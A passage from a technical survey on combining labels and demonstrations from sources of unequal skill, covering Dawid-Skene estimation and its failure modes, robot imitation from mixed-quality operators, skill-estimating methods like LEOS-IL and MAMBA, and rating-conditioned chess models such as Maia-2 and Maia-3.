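Even a small correlation between annotators' errors can badly distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose B's and C's errors have a correlation of 0.15, so that they agree on 62% of the questions instead of 56%. The product for B and C rises from 0.12 to 0.24, and the formula now estimates accuracies of 78% for A, 92% for B and 64% for C. The weighted vote then always follows B and is right on 80% of the questions, whereas an unweighted majority would be right on 85.2% and A alone on 90%.

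With three annotators, there are three products and three unknown accuracies, so nothing in the data in this example signals a problem. With four or more, different triples give separate estimates of the same person's accuracy, and conflicting estimates are a sign that something may be wrong. Parisi and colleagues show that a group of colluding annotators leaves a recognisable second pattern in the covariances, and their method can withstand such a group if it is small. Passonneau and Carpenter note that Dawid-Skene can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

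Even this check fails if all the annotators share mistakes to the same degree. If AI annotators were each right on 70% of yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.39 between any two (the average that Kohli measured among nine language models), every triple would give the same accuracy estimate of 85%, which is 15 points too high. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when several models label the same items and have different error patterns. Without some independently checked answers, it is hard to know whether their patterns differ enough.

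### Uneven difficulty and unstable skill

Questions of unequal difficulty cause a similar error, even if annotators work independently. Suppose three annotators are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, but the formula gives 86% because they always agree on the easy questions. The model would then assign a 99.6% probability to any unanimous answer, although unanimous answers are right only 95% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the hard questions. In this example, the formula still ranks the annotators correctly, but the probabilities assigned to the labels are wrong. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own field, where almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer.

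An extension called GLAD gives each item a difficulty as well as giving each annotator an ability. The probability of a correct label is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

where α_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, go further and also model how well an item separates good annotators from bad ones and how easy it is to guess. Such models need more labels per item, since each item now has unknowns of its own.

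Skill can also vary with the subject. The doctor and the lawyer from the previous section are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other. They disagree so often that the product of their labels averages −0.32. If a third annotator is right 80% of the time on both subjects, the formula gives the doctor's (2p − 1)² as −0.32, which is impossible for a square. The failure is obvious here, and estimating accuracies separately for each subject fixes it. Milder specialisation would produce plausible but wrong numbers. Raykar and colleagues admit that assuming constant skill is "not entirely true", because some radiologists are better at detecting certain kinds of lesions.

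A model that assumes the wrong kind of answer can do worse than a simple average. Language models often grade text on a scale, and Dawid-Skene treats each grade as a separate category. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when the true quality varies continuously, Dawid-Skene reliably beats the plain average of a panel of AI judges' scores only under an extra condition, however many items the judges have graded. The paper's own method weights the judges without sorting items into categories and does not need that condition.

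### One combined label or every label?

After collecting several labels per item, a developer can combine them into one before training or train on all of them. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two approaches for yes/no labels. Its theory assumes that a straight boundary separates the two classes and that annotators make random errors, more often on items near the boundary. It also assumes that no item misleads most annotators, so it leaves out shared misconceptions.

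With n items and m labels for each, the squared error in the direction of the learned boundary shrinks at these rates, ignoring constants:

| Annotators | Training on every label | Training on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled | 1/(nm) | 1/(n√m) |
| Unequally skilled, ignored in training | 1/n | 1/(n√m) |
| Unequally skilled, with well-estimated skills used in training | 1/(nm) | 1/(n√m) |

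A majority vote discards information, since 5–4 and 9–0 splits produce the same label even though the first suggests an item close to the decision boundary. Training on every label keeps that information but relies on a correct model of how annotators err. If the model wrongly treats them as equally skilled, extra labels on the same items eventually stop helping. Majority labels are less efficient but more robust to errors in the model. Estimating each annotator's skill and then training on every label combines both advantages if the estimates are good.

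Whether a model trains on majority labels or on every label also affects its calibration, meaning whether its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If each annotator has a 60% chance of saying "yes" to an item, a majority of nine annotators will say "yes" 73% of the time. A model trained on the majority labels predicts 73%, and its predictions become more extreme as the number of labels per item grows. A model trained on every label predicts 60%, which Cheng and colleagues count as calibrated because it matches the annotators. But if each question has one right answer and annotators usually find it, 73% may be closer to the chance that "yes" is correct.

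Hanada and Futami focus on that second kind of calibration. Suppose an annotator says "yes" to 80% of positive items and 10% of negative items. If half the items are positive, this annotator says "yes" to 45% of them. A model that correctly predicts 50% then looks overconfident, and adjusting it to match the labels would make it worse. More test items won't remove this bias. If the error rates are known, subtracting 0.1 from 0.45 and dividing by 0.8 − 0.1 recovers the true 50%.

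Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training on every label or only on majority labels gives better accuracy. Cheng and colleagues used 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels, and found that training on every label made a model more accurate and better calibrated than training on majority labels. They found the same on 441 hard images from CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures with about 50 labels each. On the full set they saw little difference, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. But they scored accuracy against the annotators' own labels, so these results don't directly show which model was right more often.

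Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reached a different result on CIFAR-10H. With 49 labels per image and standard training, test accuracy was 81.7% with majority labels and 80.8% with separate labels. Across training methods, the advantage of majority labels was statistically significant. Their theory favours separate labels when errors are common or labels per item are few, and their simulations on CIFAR-10 mostly agree. The evidence from real annotators is weaker. On CIFAR-10N, with three labels per image and about 18% of labels wrong, separate labels scored 89.8% and majority labels 89.5%. This difference could easily be chance, since their own test gives a p-value of 0.708, although Wei and colleagues treat it as real.

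The two sets of results are compatible. Separate labels help most when items are ambiguous or when the goal is to predict how people will respond. Majority labels are a safe choice when most items are easy and the goal is to find the right answer. A third option is to train on the probabilities from Dawid-Skene. Raykar and colleagues suggest representing a probability of 0.8 with eight positive copies of the item and two negative copies. This preserves the uncertainty without treating every annotator alike.

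### Repeated labels or more items?

With a fixed budget, each repeated label means one fewer new item. Cheng and colleagues' rates show how this affects the squared error. Let L = nm be the total number of labels, where n is the number of items and m is the number of labels per item. If annotators are equally skilled and the model trains on every label, the squared error depends only on L, so repeats and new items are equally useful. If the model trains on majority labels, the squared error is proportional to √m/L, so collecting nine labels per item triples it compared with labelling nine times as many items once. If annotators differ in skill and the model trains on every label but ignores those differences, the squared error is nine times as large.

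For training alone, this theory therefore never favours repeat labels. But it assumes that new items cost nothing and that the model has the right form. A hospital with 75 biopsied lesions can't simply obtain more. Repeat labels also make it possible to estimate annotators' skill from their agreement, and a test set needs more reliable labels than a training set does. One compromise is to have every annotator label a shared subset, estimate their accuracies from it, and assign each remaining item to one annotator.

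Adding new items also brings diminishing returns. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) trained a classifier on outdoor camera images, 96% of which had a single vote.

| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 703 | 61.2% |
| 1,405 | 65.0% |
| 3,513 | 68.2% |
| 7,025 | 70.2% |
| 14,049 | 71.0% |

The first doubling added 3.8 percentage points, and the last added only 0.8. The study did not test whether repeats would have helped more at that stage. The test labels also came from the crowd, so mistakes in them may hide some of the later improvement.

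Collecting repeated labels for a task costs less if collection stops once the result is clear. *Minority Reports* (2025) tested this on labelling records for more than 200,000 tasks from a professional platform. Stopping early cut costs by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels that the full set of repeats would have given. Stopping early therefore loses little if the goal is to recover the majority label, but that label can still be wrong.

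Choosing which items to recheck also helps. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues for using a trained network to pick out labels that look wrong, instead of rechecking items at random. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared methods for choosing which texts people should label next, and found that methods that accounted for annotators' mistakes did better than those that only looked for informative texts.

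## What happens when demonstrations of unequal skill are pooled in practice?

In the best-measured case, a robot policy trained on a mixture of skilled and unskilled operators' demonstrations had a lower success rate than the average of two policies, each trained on one group alone. When each attempt was given plenty of time, the mixed policy did worse than even the policy trained only on the unskilled group. But adding the unskilled operators' demonstrations to a small skilled set helped. In simulation, methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill have outperformed every demonstrator, but the data were built to fit the methods' assumptions. A learner that can run the experts and observe rewards can outperform the best of them by following whichever expert has the highest expected reward from each state.

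### What a demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues measured how many demonstrations from robomimic's "worse" operators match a given number from its "better" ones. They used recordings of the Square and Can tasks by the two operators in each group. For Square, they assembled training sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with the worse operators supplying none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each set. They used behaviour cloning to train a recurrent network, which has a short memory of recent steps, on each set with 12 or 24 random seeds. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds. They recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could score the same attempts under any shorter time limit.

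The *data multiple* is how many times larger a set must be to reach the same success rate as an all-better set. Guo and colleagues found it by plotting the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitting parallel straight lines, one for each kind of set. The horizontal gap between two lines is the logarithm of the multiple. On Square with robomimic's 25-second limit, the all-worse line lies about 0.44 to the right of the all-better line, which gives a multiple of 1.55, so about 62 worse demonstrations produce the same success rate as 40 better ones.

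This figure is an average over the sizes tested. The lines for sets containing worse demonstrations were somewhat flatter, so the multiple probably grows with the amount of data, by an estimated 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations (95% interval 5% to 68%).

The multiple also depends on how long the robot has to finish.

| Time limit | All-worse multiple, Square | All-worse multiple, Can |
|---|---|---|
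| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On Square, most of the gap comes from policies finishing after the time limit. The policies copied their operators' pace. Among successes that needed only one grasp, policies trained on worse demonstrations took 1.95 times as long from grasp to goal as policies trained on better ones, and the operators differed by a factor of 1.74. Even with a generous limit of 100 seconds, the all-worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time. On Can, extra time removed only about a quarter of the gap, so the worse demonstrations there must differ in some way other than speed.

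### The extra cost of mixing

If each demonstration were worth as much in a mixed set as in a set from its own group, a half-and-half set on Square would be worth 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82 of an all-better set of the same size, so it would need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations to match it. The actual mixed set needed 13% more than that (95% interval 6% to 21%), and the excess stayed at 13–14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On Can, the excess was 9% (interval 1% to 17%).

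The success rates with 100 demonstrations of Square show the effect more directly.

| Training set | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All better | 55% | 57% |
| Half and half | 38% | 47% |
| All worse | 35% | 52% |

Replacing half of the worse demonstrations with better ones lowered the success rate within 100 seconds by 5 percentage points (interval 1 to 9). This did not happen with 24 demonstrations, where the success rate was about 10% for both the mixed and all-worse sets.

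One possible explanation was that robomimic's software gives the worse demonstrations more weight, because it samples short sequences from anywhere in the data and those demonstrations are longer. Guo and colleagues tested this by training 576 more policies, half of them with a sampler that weights every demonstration equally. The excess at 25 seconds was 14% with the new sampler and 15% with the old one. In any case, a weighted average of the two groups' separate values cannot fall below both, so reweighting could not explain a mixture that does.

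### Why the mixture falls below the average

The average-return theorem compares an ideal clone with its demonstrators, whereas this experiment compares real clones with each other. All of robomimic's human demonstrations end in success, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CuraEval*, a study of methods for filtering demonstrations. On Square, only 13 of the 100 demonstrations from the worse operators run past 25 seconds. An ideal clone would therefore succeed within that limit every time if trained on the better operators, at least 87% of the time if trained on the worse ones, and at least 93.5% of the time if trained on equal numbers from each. The real policies succeeded 55%, 35% and 38% of the time, respectively. Most of their failures came from imperfect imitation, and the theorem doesn't cover which data are hardest to imitate.

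Limited data is part of the explanation, because a mixed set of 100 demonstrations contains only 50 examples of each group's way of doing the task. If the two groups' demonstrations didn't help each other, the mixed policy should perform like policies trained on 50 demonstrations, which would succeed a little under 30% of the time within 100 seconds, according to the fitted lines. It reached 47%, so the two groups' demonstrations help each other considerably, though less than demonstrations from the same group do.

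Conflicting habits probably account for much of the rest. If one operator moves the gripper two centimetres where another moves it one, the network is trained to produce different actions for nearly the same input. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with this kind of conflict in speed, which can occur even between equally skilled operators. With 40 demonstrations in total, policies trained on data from one of the two better operators clearly outperformed policies trained on data from both. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 20% to 31%.

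The effect of pooling also depends on which operators are paired. With 100 demonstrations, combining either better operator with worse operator 1 took about 30% more demonstrations than predicted, but combining one better operator with worse operator 2 took about 15% fewer. Most of this difference may reflect individual ability, since the prediction used group averages and worse operator 2's demonstrations were far more useful than worse operator 1's. Worse operator 2's demonstrations were even slightly more useful than those of one operator labeled "okay" in robomimic.

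In a smaller experiment with 100 demonstrations, the choice of model mattered more than the operators' skill. A diffusion policy succeeded within 100 seconds in 76% of attempts after training on better demonstrations and 75% after training on worse ones. The recurrent network succeeded in 56% and 55% with the same data. Its memory resets every half-second, which may make it harder to keep to one operator's pace, though the experiment didn't isolate this effect. The experiment also didn't settle whether a diffusion policy avoids the extra harm from mixing demonstrations. The estimated extra harm at 25 seconds was about 10%, but the interval ran from −9% to 35%.

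### Adding weak demonstrations

A team that already has worse demonstrations should probably use them. Guo and colleagues started with sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 better demonstrations and found that adding an equal number of worse ones raised success in all four cases. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped as much as adding about 18 better ones. With unlimited data, adding a demonstrator who is below the existing average lowers the reward, but these sets were so small that the benefit of more examples outweighed the harm from lower quality.

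Recording new worse demonstrations is harder to justify. On Square, they last almost twice as long as better ones, and at the 25-second limit 1.55 of them are needed to replace one better demonstration, so the recording time triples. For a new dataset, hiring the worse operators saves money only if their hourly pay is less than about a third of the better operators'. For adding to an existing better set, the threshold is about a quarter, because worse demonstrations help less when mixed with better ones.

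### Filtering the pool

Another option is to collect demonstrations from everyone and discard the weakest before training. Xu and colleagues tested filters for doing this on all 300 robomimic demonstrations of Square, including those from the two "okay" operators. They compared each filter with a random selection of the same size and with the full set. The table gives the success rates of diffusion policies for three of the filters. One kept the shortest demonstrations, and another, called CUPID, kept those that seemed to contribute most to a trained policy's successes in test runs. The third kept those whose paths added the most variety.

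| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID | Most varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | | | |

Keeping the shortest half was significantly better than keeping a random half, but no better than keeping everything. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the filters was significantly better than the full set. Useful gains remain possible, since the interval for CUPID with 225 demonstrations runs from −1.5 to +6.1 percentage points.

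Choosing mostly skilled operators' recordings didn't help when the set was small. The 75 shortest demonstrations included 60 from the better operators and only 3 from the worse ones, but did no better than a random 75. Quick, clean recordings may show too few of the awkward situations a robot gets into, and they contain fewer steps to learn from. The variety filter selected 51 demonstrations from the worse operators and 2 from the better ones, and it did far worse than random selection.

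Some quality scores measure something simpler than intended. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores a recording by adding up the power at all frequencies in the robot hand's path. Xu and colleagues show that this sum equals the recording's length squared times the hand's average squared distance from the origin. That distance hardly varies within a task, so the score ranks recordings of the Square task almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999. Shuffling the positions would not change the score, so it can't detect jerky movement. Length can still be a useful guide. When people taught a robot to open a microwave, dropping the worst-scoring 40% of each person's demonstrations improved the trained policies, although each policy had only 20 test attempts.

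A filter can appear to work under one test but not another. Xu and colleagues first scored each policy by the best result among copies saved during training, with 50 attempts per copy. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they scored only the final copy, with 200 attempts and different starting positions, the same training runs gave 80.5% for the full set and 79.5% for the filtered one. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which may explain part of the reversal, but the researchers also changed the number of attempts and the starting positions.

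Filtering helps more when the pool includes failures. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses ten successful recordings as a reference and keeps the data that most help a model predict them. On real robots, the resulting policies succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. Even then, the demonstrations that look most skilful are not always the best to copy. In the TuckBox task described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), selecting for quality made the policy worse because the higher-quality demonstrations taught a strategy that broke down easily in testing.

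### Estimating skill by guessing the demonstrator

Pan and colleagues use the record of who made each demonstration to estimate skill. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. If ρ*(s,a) and ρ_sub(s,a) are the frequencies of a state and action under the two policies, demonstrator i's data follow

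$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

where α_i is the demonstrator's unknown skill.

The learner begins with a question it can check, namely who produced a given state and action. Suppose two demonstrators have skills of 0.9 and 0.1 and supply equal amounts of data. An action that is certainly optimal came from the first with probability 0.9, and one that is certainly suboptimal came from the first with probability 0.1. If f is the probability that an action is optimal, the probability that it came from the first demonstrator is 0.1 + 0.8f. A classifier that gives the first demonstrator a probability of 0.74 therefore implies that f = 0.8. With more demonstrators, and μ_i as each one's share of the data, the formula is

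$$P(i|s,a) = \frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)]}$$

The network outputs f, and the formula converts it into a guess about the demonstrator. Training the classifier to guess correctly also trains f. If all demonstrators had the same skill, f would cancel out and the classifier would learn nothing about optimality.

The formula requires each demonstrator's skill, so LEOS-IL alternates between training the network and estimating the skills, much like the Dawid-Skene loop. It starts with random skills between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the network. It then labels every action with f above 0.5 as optimal, sets each demonstrator's skill to the fraction of their actions with that label, and trains again. The estimated skills sometimes collapse to nearly the same value, and the procedure then restarts from new random values.

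The loop can also end up with the good and bad policies reversed, because swapping them and replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i fits the data equally well. Inferring annotators' accuracy from their agreement has the same ambiguity. To resolve it, an expert checks the labels of five state-action pairs, and the method reverses all its labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking a single pair worked about as well.

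In the last stage, an agent practises the task by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − f) that is larger for actions that look more optimal. The network keeps learning from the agent's attempts and repeatedly reselects the highest-scoring part of the demonstrations as its examples of good behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated locomotion tasks. Six demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, mixed from a fully trained policy and an early, weaker copy of it. Skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the wide-range setting and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the low-skill setting. The table compares the results with the best demonstrator's score, calculated as the average of the two policies' returns weighted by skill.

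| Task | Wide range: best demonstrator | Cloning | LEOS-IL | Low skill: best demonstrator | Cloning | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,216 | 1,342 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 1,473 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,756 | 2,318 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 3,754 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 310 | 21 | 305 | 86 | 28 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,130 | 308 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 437 | 2,962 |

In the low-skill setting, LEOS-IL beat every demonstrator on all four tasks because it targets the optimal policy, which appears occasionally in everyone's data. In the wide-range setting, it did not beat the best demonstrator, who was already close to optimal.

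Cloning fell far below the average return an ideal clone would earn, which is about 4,016 for Ant in the wide-range setting. On the other three tasks, it earned less than the clumsy policy alone. Some of this shortfall came from instability late in training. On Swimmer in the wide-range setting, the best copy saved during training scored 329, but the last five averaged 21.

The skill estimates were accurate to within 0.004 in the wide-range setting. In the low-skill setting, they were in the right order but too high. On Ant, for example, the method estimated skills of 0.05 and 0.15 as about 0.15 and 0.25. At first, only 43–79% of the actions it labelled optimal were optimal. This rose to 88–99.9% after practice and relabelling.

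Two features of the test favour the method. First, Pan and colleagues set the fraction of the data that it treats as optimal to the true average. When they used 20% instead of the correct 10% on Ant, its score fell from 5,932 to 1,756. Setting the fraction too low did much less harm, as 5% gave 5,888. Second, the data came from exactly two policies, as the method assumes. Real demonstrators also have different habits, which the method could mistake for differences in skill. For example, a classifier could easily tell two equally good drivers apart by the side on which they pass an obstacle.

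### Earlier models of mistakes

Two older methods also estimate skill from demonstrators' identities, but they assume different kinds of mistakes.

| Method | What a mistake looks like | Practises the task? |
|---|---|---|
| VILD (2019) | The best action, carried out with noise that depends on the demonstrator | Yes |
| ILEED (2022) | A random action, or the best one with extra spread | No |
| LEOS-IL (2026) | An action from one suboptimal policy that all demonstrators share | Yes |

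Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) expected ordinary imitation to average over the demonstrators and so reach only average performance. *VILD*, their paper, treats a demonstrator as someone who knows what to do but does it imprecisely. Their method estimates how imprecise each person is, and a reward function that would explain the actions they intended. An agent then learns by practising with that reward, which helps it cope with states that nobody recorded.

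ILEED comes from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. With a finite set of actions A, it models demonstrator i as

$$\pi_i(a|s) = e_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1-e_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where π* is the optimal policy and e_i(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in state s. With four actions and an expertise of 0.6, someone takes the single best action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Expertise can vary between states, so one person can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. LEOS-IL, by contrast, gives each person one overall skill level. ILEED fits the policy and the expertise levels together, and it improved on competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, by 7% on average.

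If mistakes are spread evenly over the actions, no single mistake is more common than the best action, as with the single noisy expert in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3. Given unlimited data, an ordinary clone at a low temperature would also find the best action, so ILEED's advantage here presumably comes from needing less data. But ILEED's model doesn't fit consistent mistakes, such as those of a driver who always brakes late. On Pan and colleagues' data, where the mistakes came from a real but clumsy policy, ILEED did about as well as cloning on Ant (1,428 against 1,342) and worse on HalfCheetah (1,526 against 2,318) in the wide-range setting.

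### Following the best expert in each state

A learner that can observe rewards doesn't have to infer skill from identities. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, consider a learner that can also ask any expert to take over in the middle of a task. Let V^k(s) be expert k's *value* in state s, meaning the return that expert would collect from there to the end. The benchmark in each state is the highest of these values:

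$$f_{\max}(s) = \max_k V^k(s)$$

A policy that always copies the expert with the highest value in the current state does at least as well as this benchmark. Suppose expert k has the highest value in state s, and following k for one step gives a reward r and leads to state s′. Another expert may now have the highest value, and switching to that expert can't be worse than staying with k. The full proof works backwards from the end of the task. If the policy's return V from s′ onwards is at least the benchmark there, then

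$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + V(s')] \ge \mathbb{E}[r + f_{\max}(s')] \ge \mathbb{E}[r + V^k(s')] = V^k(s)$$

The example of the two guides, each of whom knows only the fork on the other's path, shows how much switching can help. Either guide alone always gets lost, but a walker who switches guides at the fork always reaches the hut.

The benchmark can also be higher than the best single expert's return. For example, one robot operator might always succeed when the can starts on the left and never when it starts on the right, while another does the reverse. If both starting positions are equally likely, each operator succeeds half the time, but choosing the better operator for each position succeeds every time. In general, the average of the best expert's return at each starting position is at least as high as any single expert's average return.

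The algorithm, MAMBA, looks one step ahead and favors the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and f_max in the next state. This can help even when one expert is best in every state, where following the best expert would only copy that expert. Since the experts' values are unknown, the learner runs its own policy up to a random moment and then lets a randomly chosen expert finish. The rewards collected after the switch are used to train an estimate of that expert's value.

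The guaranteed performance of the best policy found is the benchmark plus a possible improvement, minus three losses. These arise because the policy network may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the value estimates may be biased, and the samples are noisy. More rounds of training reduce the loss from noise, but not from a constant bias in the values. Accuracy is especially important because the learner takes the highest of several value estimates, so it must estimate every expert's value well.

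Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with partly trained experts. It learned faster than both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitated only the best expert. In the simpler tasks, adding strictly weaker experts helped further. The benefit shrank for more complex bodies, because the learner had to estimate more values from the same number of runs. For those bodies, each round of training used 256 runs. Programs can supply that many on demand, but human operators can't. Recordings of human operators also don't show what they would have achieved from a state they never reached.

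## Can a model be told which level of skill to imitate?

A model can imitate a chosen level of skill if its training examples are tagged by quality and the user asks for the best tag. Its answers will be about as good as the examples with that tag, which can be far better than the pool as a whole, but the model doesn't gain skill that those examples lack. Tags based on results need more care because a good result can come from luck. Telling a language model to answer as an expert is less reliable because ordinary text has no consistent quality tags. In a 2026 test, this instruction lowered accuracy on factual questions.

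### How a tag changes the weights

Each training example now has three parts: a question x, a tag q such as "gold" or "bronze", and an answer y. Cross-entropy training still reproduces the proportions of answers in the data, but among examples with the same question and tag. After training, the user adds "gold" to every question.

If the tag depends only on who gave the answer, Bayes' rule gives each expert a new source weight:

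$$\bar f(y|x,q) = \sum_i g(i|x,q)\, f_i(y|x), \qquad g(i|x,q) = \frac{g(i|x)\,P(q|i)}{\sum_j g(j|x)\,P(q|j)}$$

Suppose annotators A, B and C supply equal numbers of labels, and a supervisor who knows them slightly marks 90% of A's labels as gold, 50% of B's and 10% of C's, without checking any answers. A then supplies 60% of the gold labels, B 33% and C 7%. A model sampling at temperature 1 is right 84.7% of the time when the user asks for gold, compared with 76.7% without tags. If the supervisor marked all of A's labels as gold and nobody else's, the model would match A's 90% accuracy. No tag of this kind can raise accuracy above 90% at temperature 1, because the model's accuracy is still a weighted average of the three annotators' accuracies.

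A tag can also depend on the answer. The model's probability for each answer is then multiplied by how often that answer earns the tag:

$$\bar f(y|x,q) = \bar f(y|x)\,\frac{P(q|x,y)}{P(q|x)}$$

If a checker judges 80% of labels correctly and marks the ones that look right as gold, 92.9% of the gold labels are right. The model then beats A, but only because the checker added information that the annotators' labels didn't contain. Either way, an ideal model at temperature 1 is right exactly as often as the gold labels for the same questions. Lowering the temperature makes the model's answer a vote among the gold labels, with the same benefits and risks as any other vote.

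With unlimited data, training on only the gold labels would produce the same predictor. Tags are useful because real data are limited, and a model can learn from bronze examples what a scan looks like or how a gripper moves without copying their mistakes. If the user asks for "platinum" and no training example has that tag, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the model's output depends on how it generalises.

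### Chess models that take a rating

Lichess game records already include players' ratings, which can serve as skill tags. A rating describes the player rather than the move, so a master's blunder is tagged with a master's rating. Maia-2, a model from 2024, takes a position and both players' rating bands and predicts the move that a person in the band of the player to move would make.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, replaced the bands with a continuous scale. (Their architecture is unrelated to the rating-capped ChessFormer models described earlier.) Their human-imitating model, Maia-3, learns one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and represents a rating k as a mixture of the two:

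$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A rating of 1500 is thus 70% weak and 30% strong. The training games came from Lichess and were resampled so that all skill levels were equally common. On 884,049 test positions, Maia-3's top prediction matched the human move 57.1% of the time, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the best earlier system. That earlier system was more than four times as large as Maia-3 and searched ahead. Some of the gain over Maia-2 comes from giving the model the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

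These figures measure how well the model predicts people's moves, not how closely its own play matches a requested rating. If players rated 1500 make some of their mistakes at random, a model that always plays their most common move should be stronger than 1500. Sampling from the predicted moves would probably imitate them more faithfully.

The scale lets a user request a rating of 4000, but the strongest humans are rated only about 3000, so no human games show how a 4000-rated player would play. To get engine-strength play, Monroe and colleagues trained a separate model of the same design on games that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself.

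A rating tag also provides information that the opening moves often don't. The method in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* identifies the correct rating band out of seven only 31.7% of the time from the first 16 half-moves.

### What happens inside Maia-2 at a low rating

When a user asks Maia-2 for a weak player's move, the model might fail to register what matters on the board, or it might register it and choose a bad move anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations on 1,147,280 positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move at some higher rating without switching back. It counted a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

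They first defined 172 yes/no concepts that a program can check from the board alone, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces or whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. For each concept and each of the 11 rating bands, they trained linear probes to detect the concept from Maia-2's internal activations. Each probe's training set had equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%.

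The probes averaged about 96% accuracy on new positions. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the rating bands. Probes trained at the highest rating scored about 93% when applied to activations at the lowest, so the information was also in much the same form at both ratings.

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the good moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts, using the moves Maia-2 makes at its highest rating as the targets. In another test, they left all the parameters unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model found the best move.

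| Requested rating | Unchanged | Features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%. When the researchers retrained the last layer using activations from the highest rating alone, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200. They conclude that the model's knowledge of these concepts remains available at every level, and that the requested rating mainly changes how the model uses it.

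The probe result is less surprising given Maia-2's design. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect, so facts about the current position can easily carry through to the later layers. The probed concepts also leave out planning several moves ahead, which may be where weak and strong players differ most.

The retraining result is stronger evidence, but it probably overstates how much unused skill the model had. Each new layer was trained only on positions where the best move dealt with one concept. A layer trained on threats to the piece on e4 could therefore learn to move or defend that piece without learning much about whether the threat matters. These layers did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues think this shows that each layer unlocks specific knowledge, but such a shortcut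 could also explain it.

The study supports the view that a weak answer can understate what a model has learned. It doesn't show any ability above the highest rating, because every target was a move that Maia-2 already makes at that rating. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may work differently, and that a weaker answer isn't evidence of deliberate concealment.

### Tags that record the outcome

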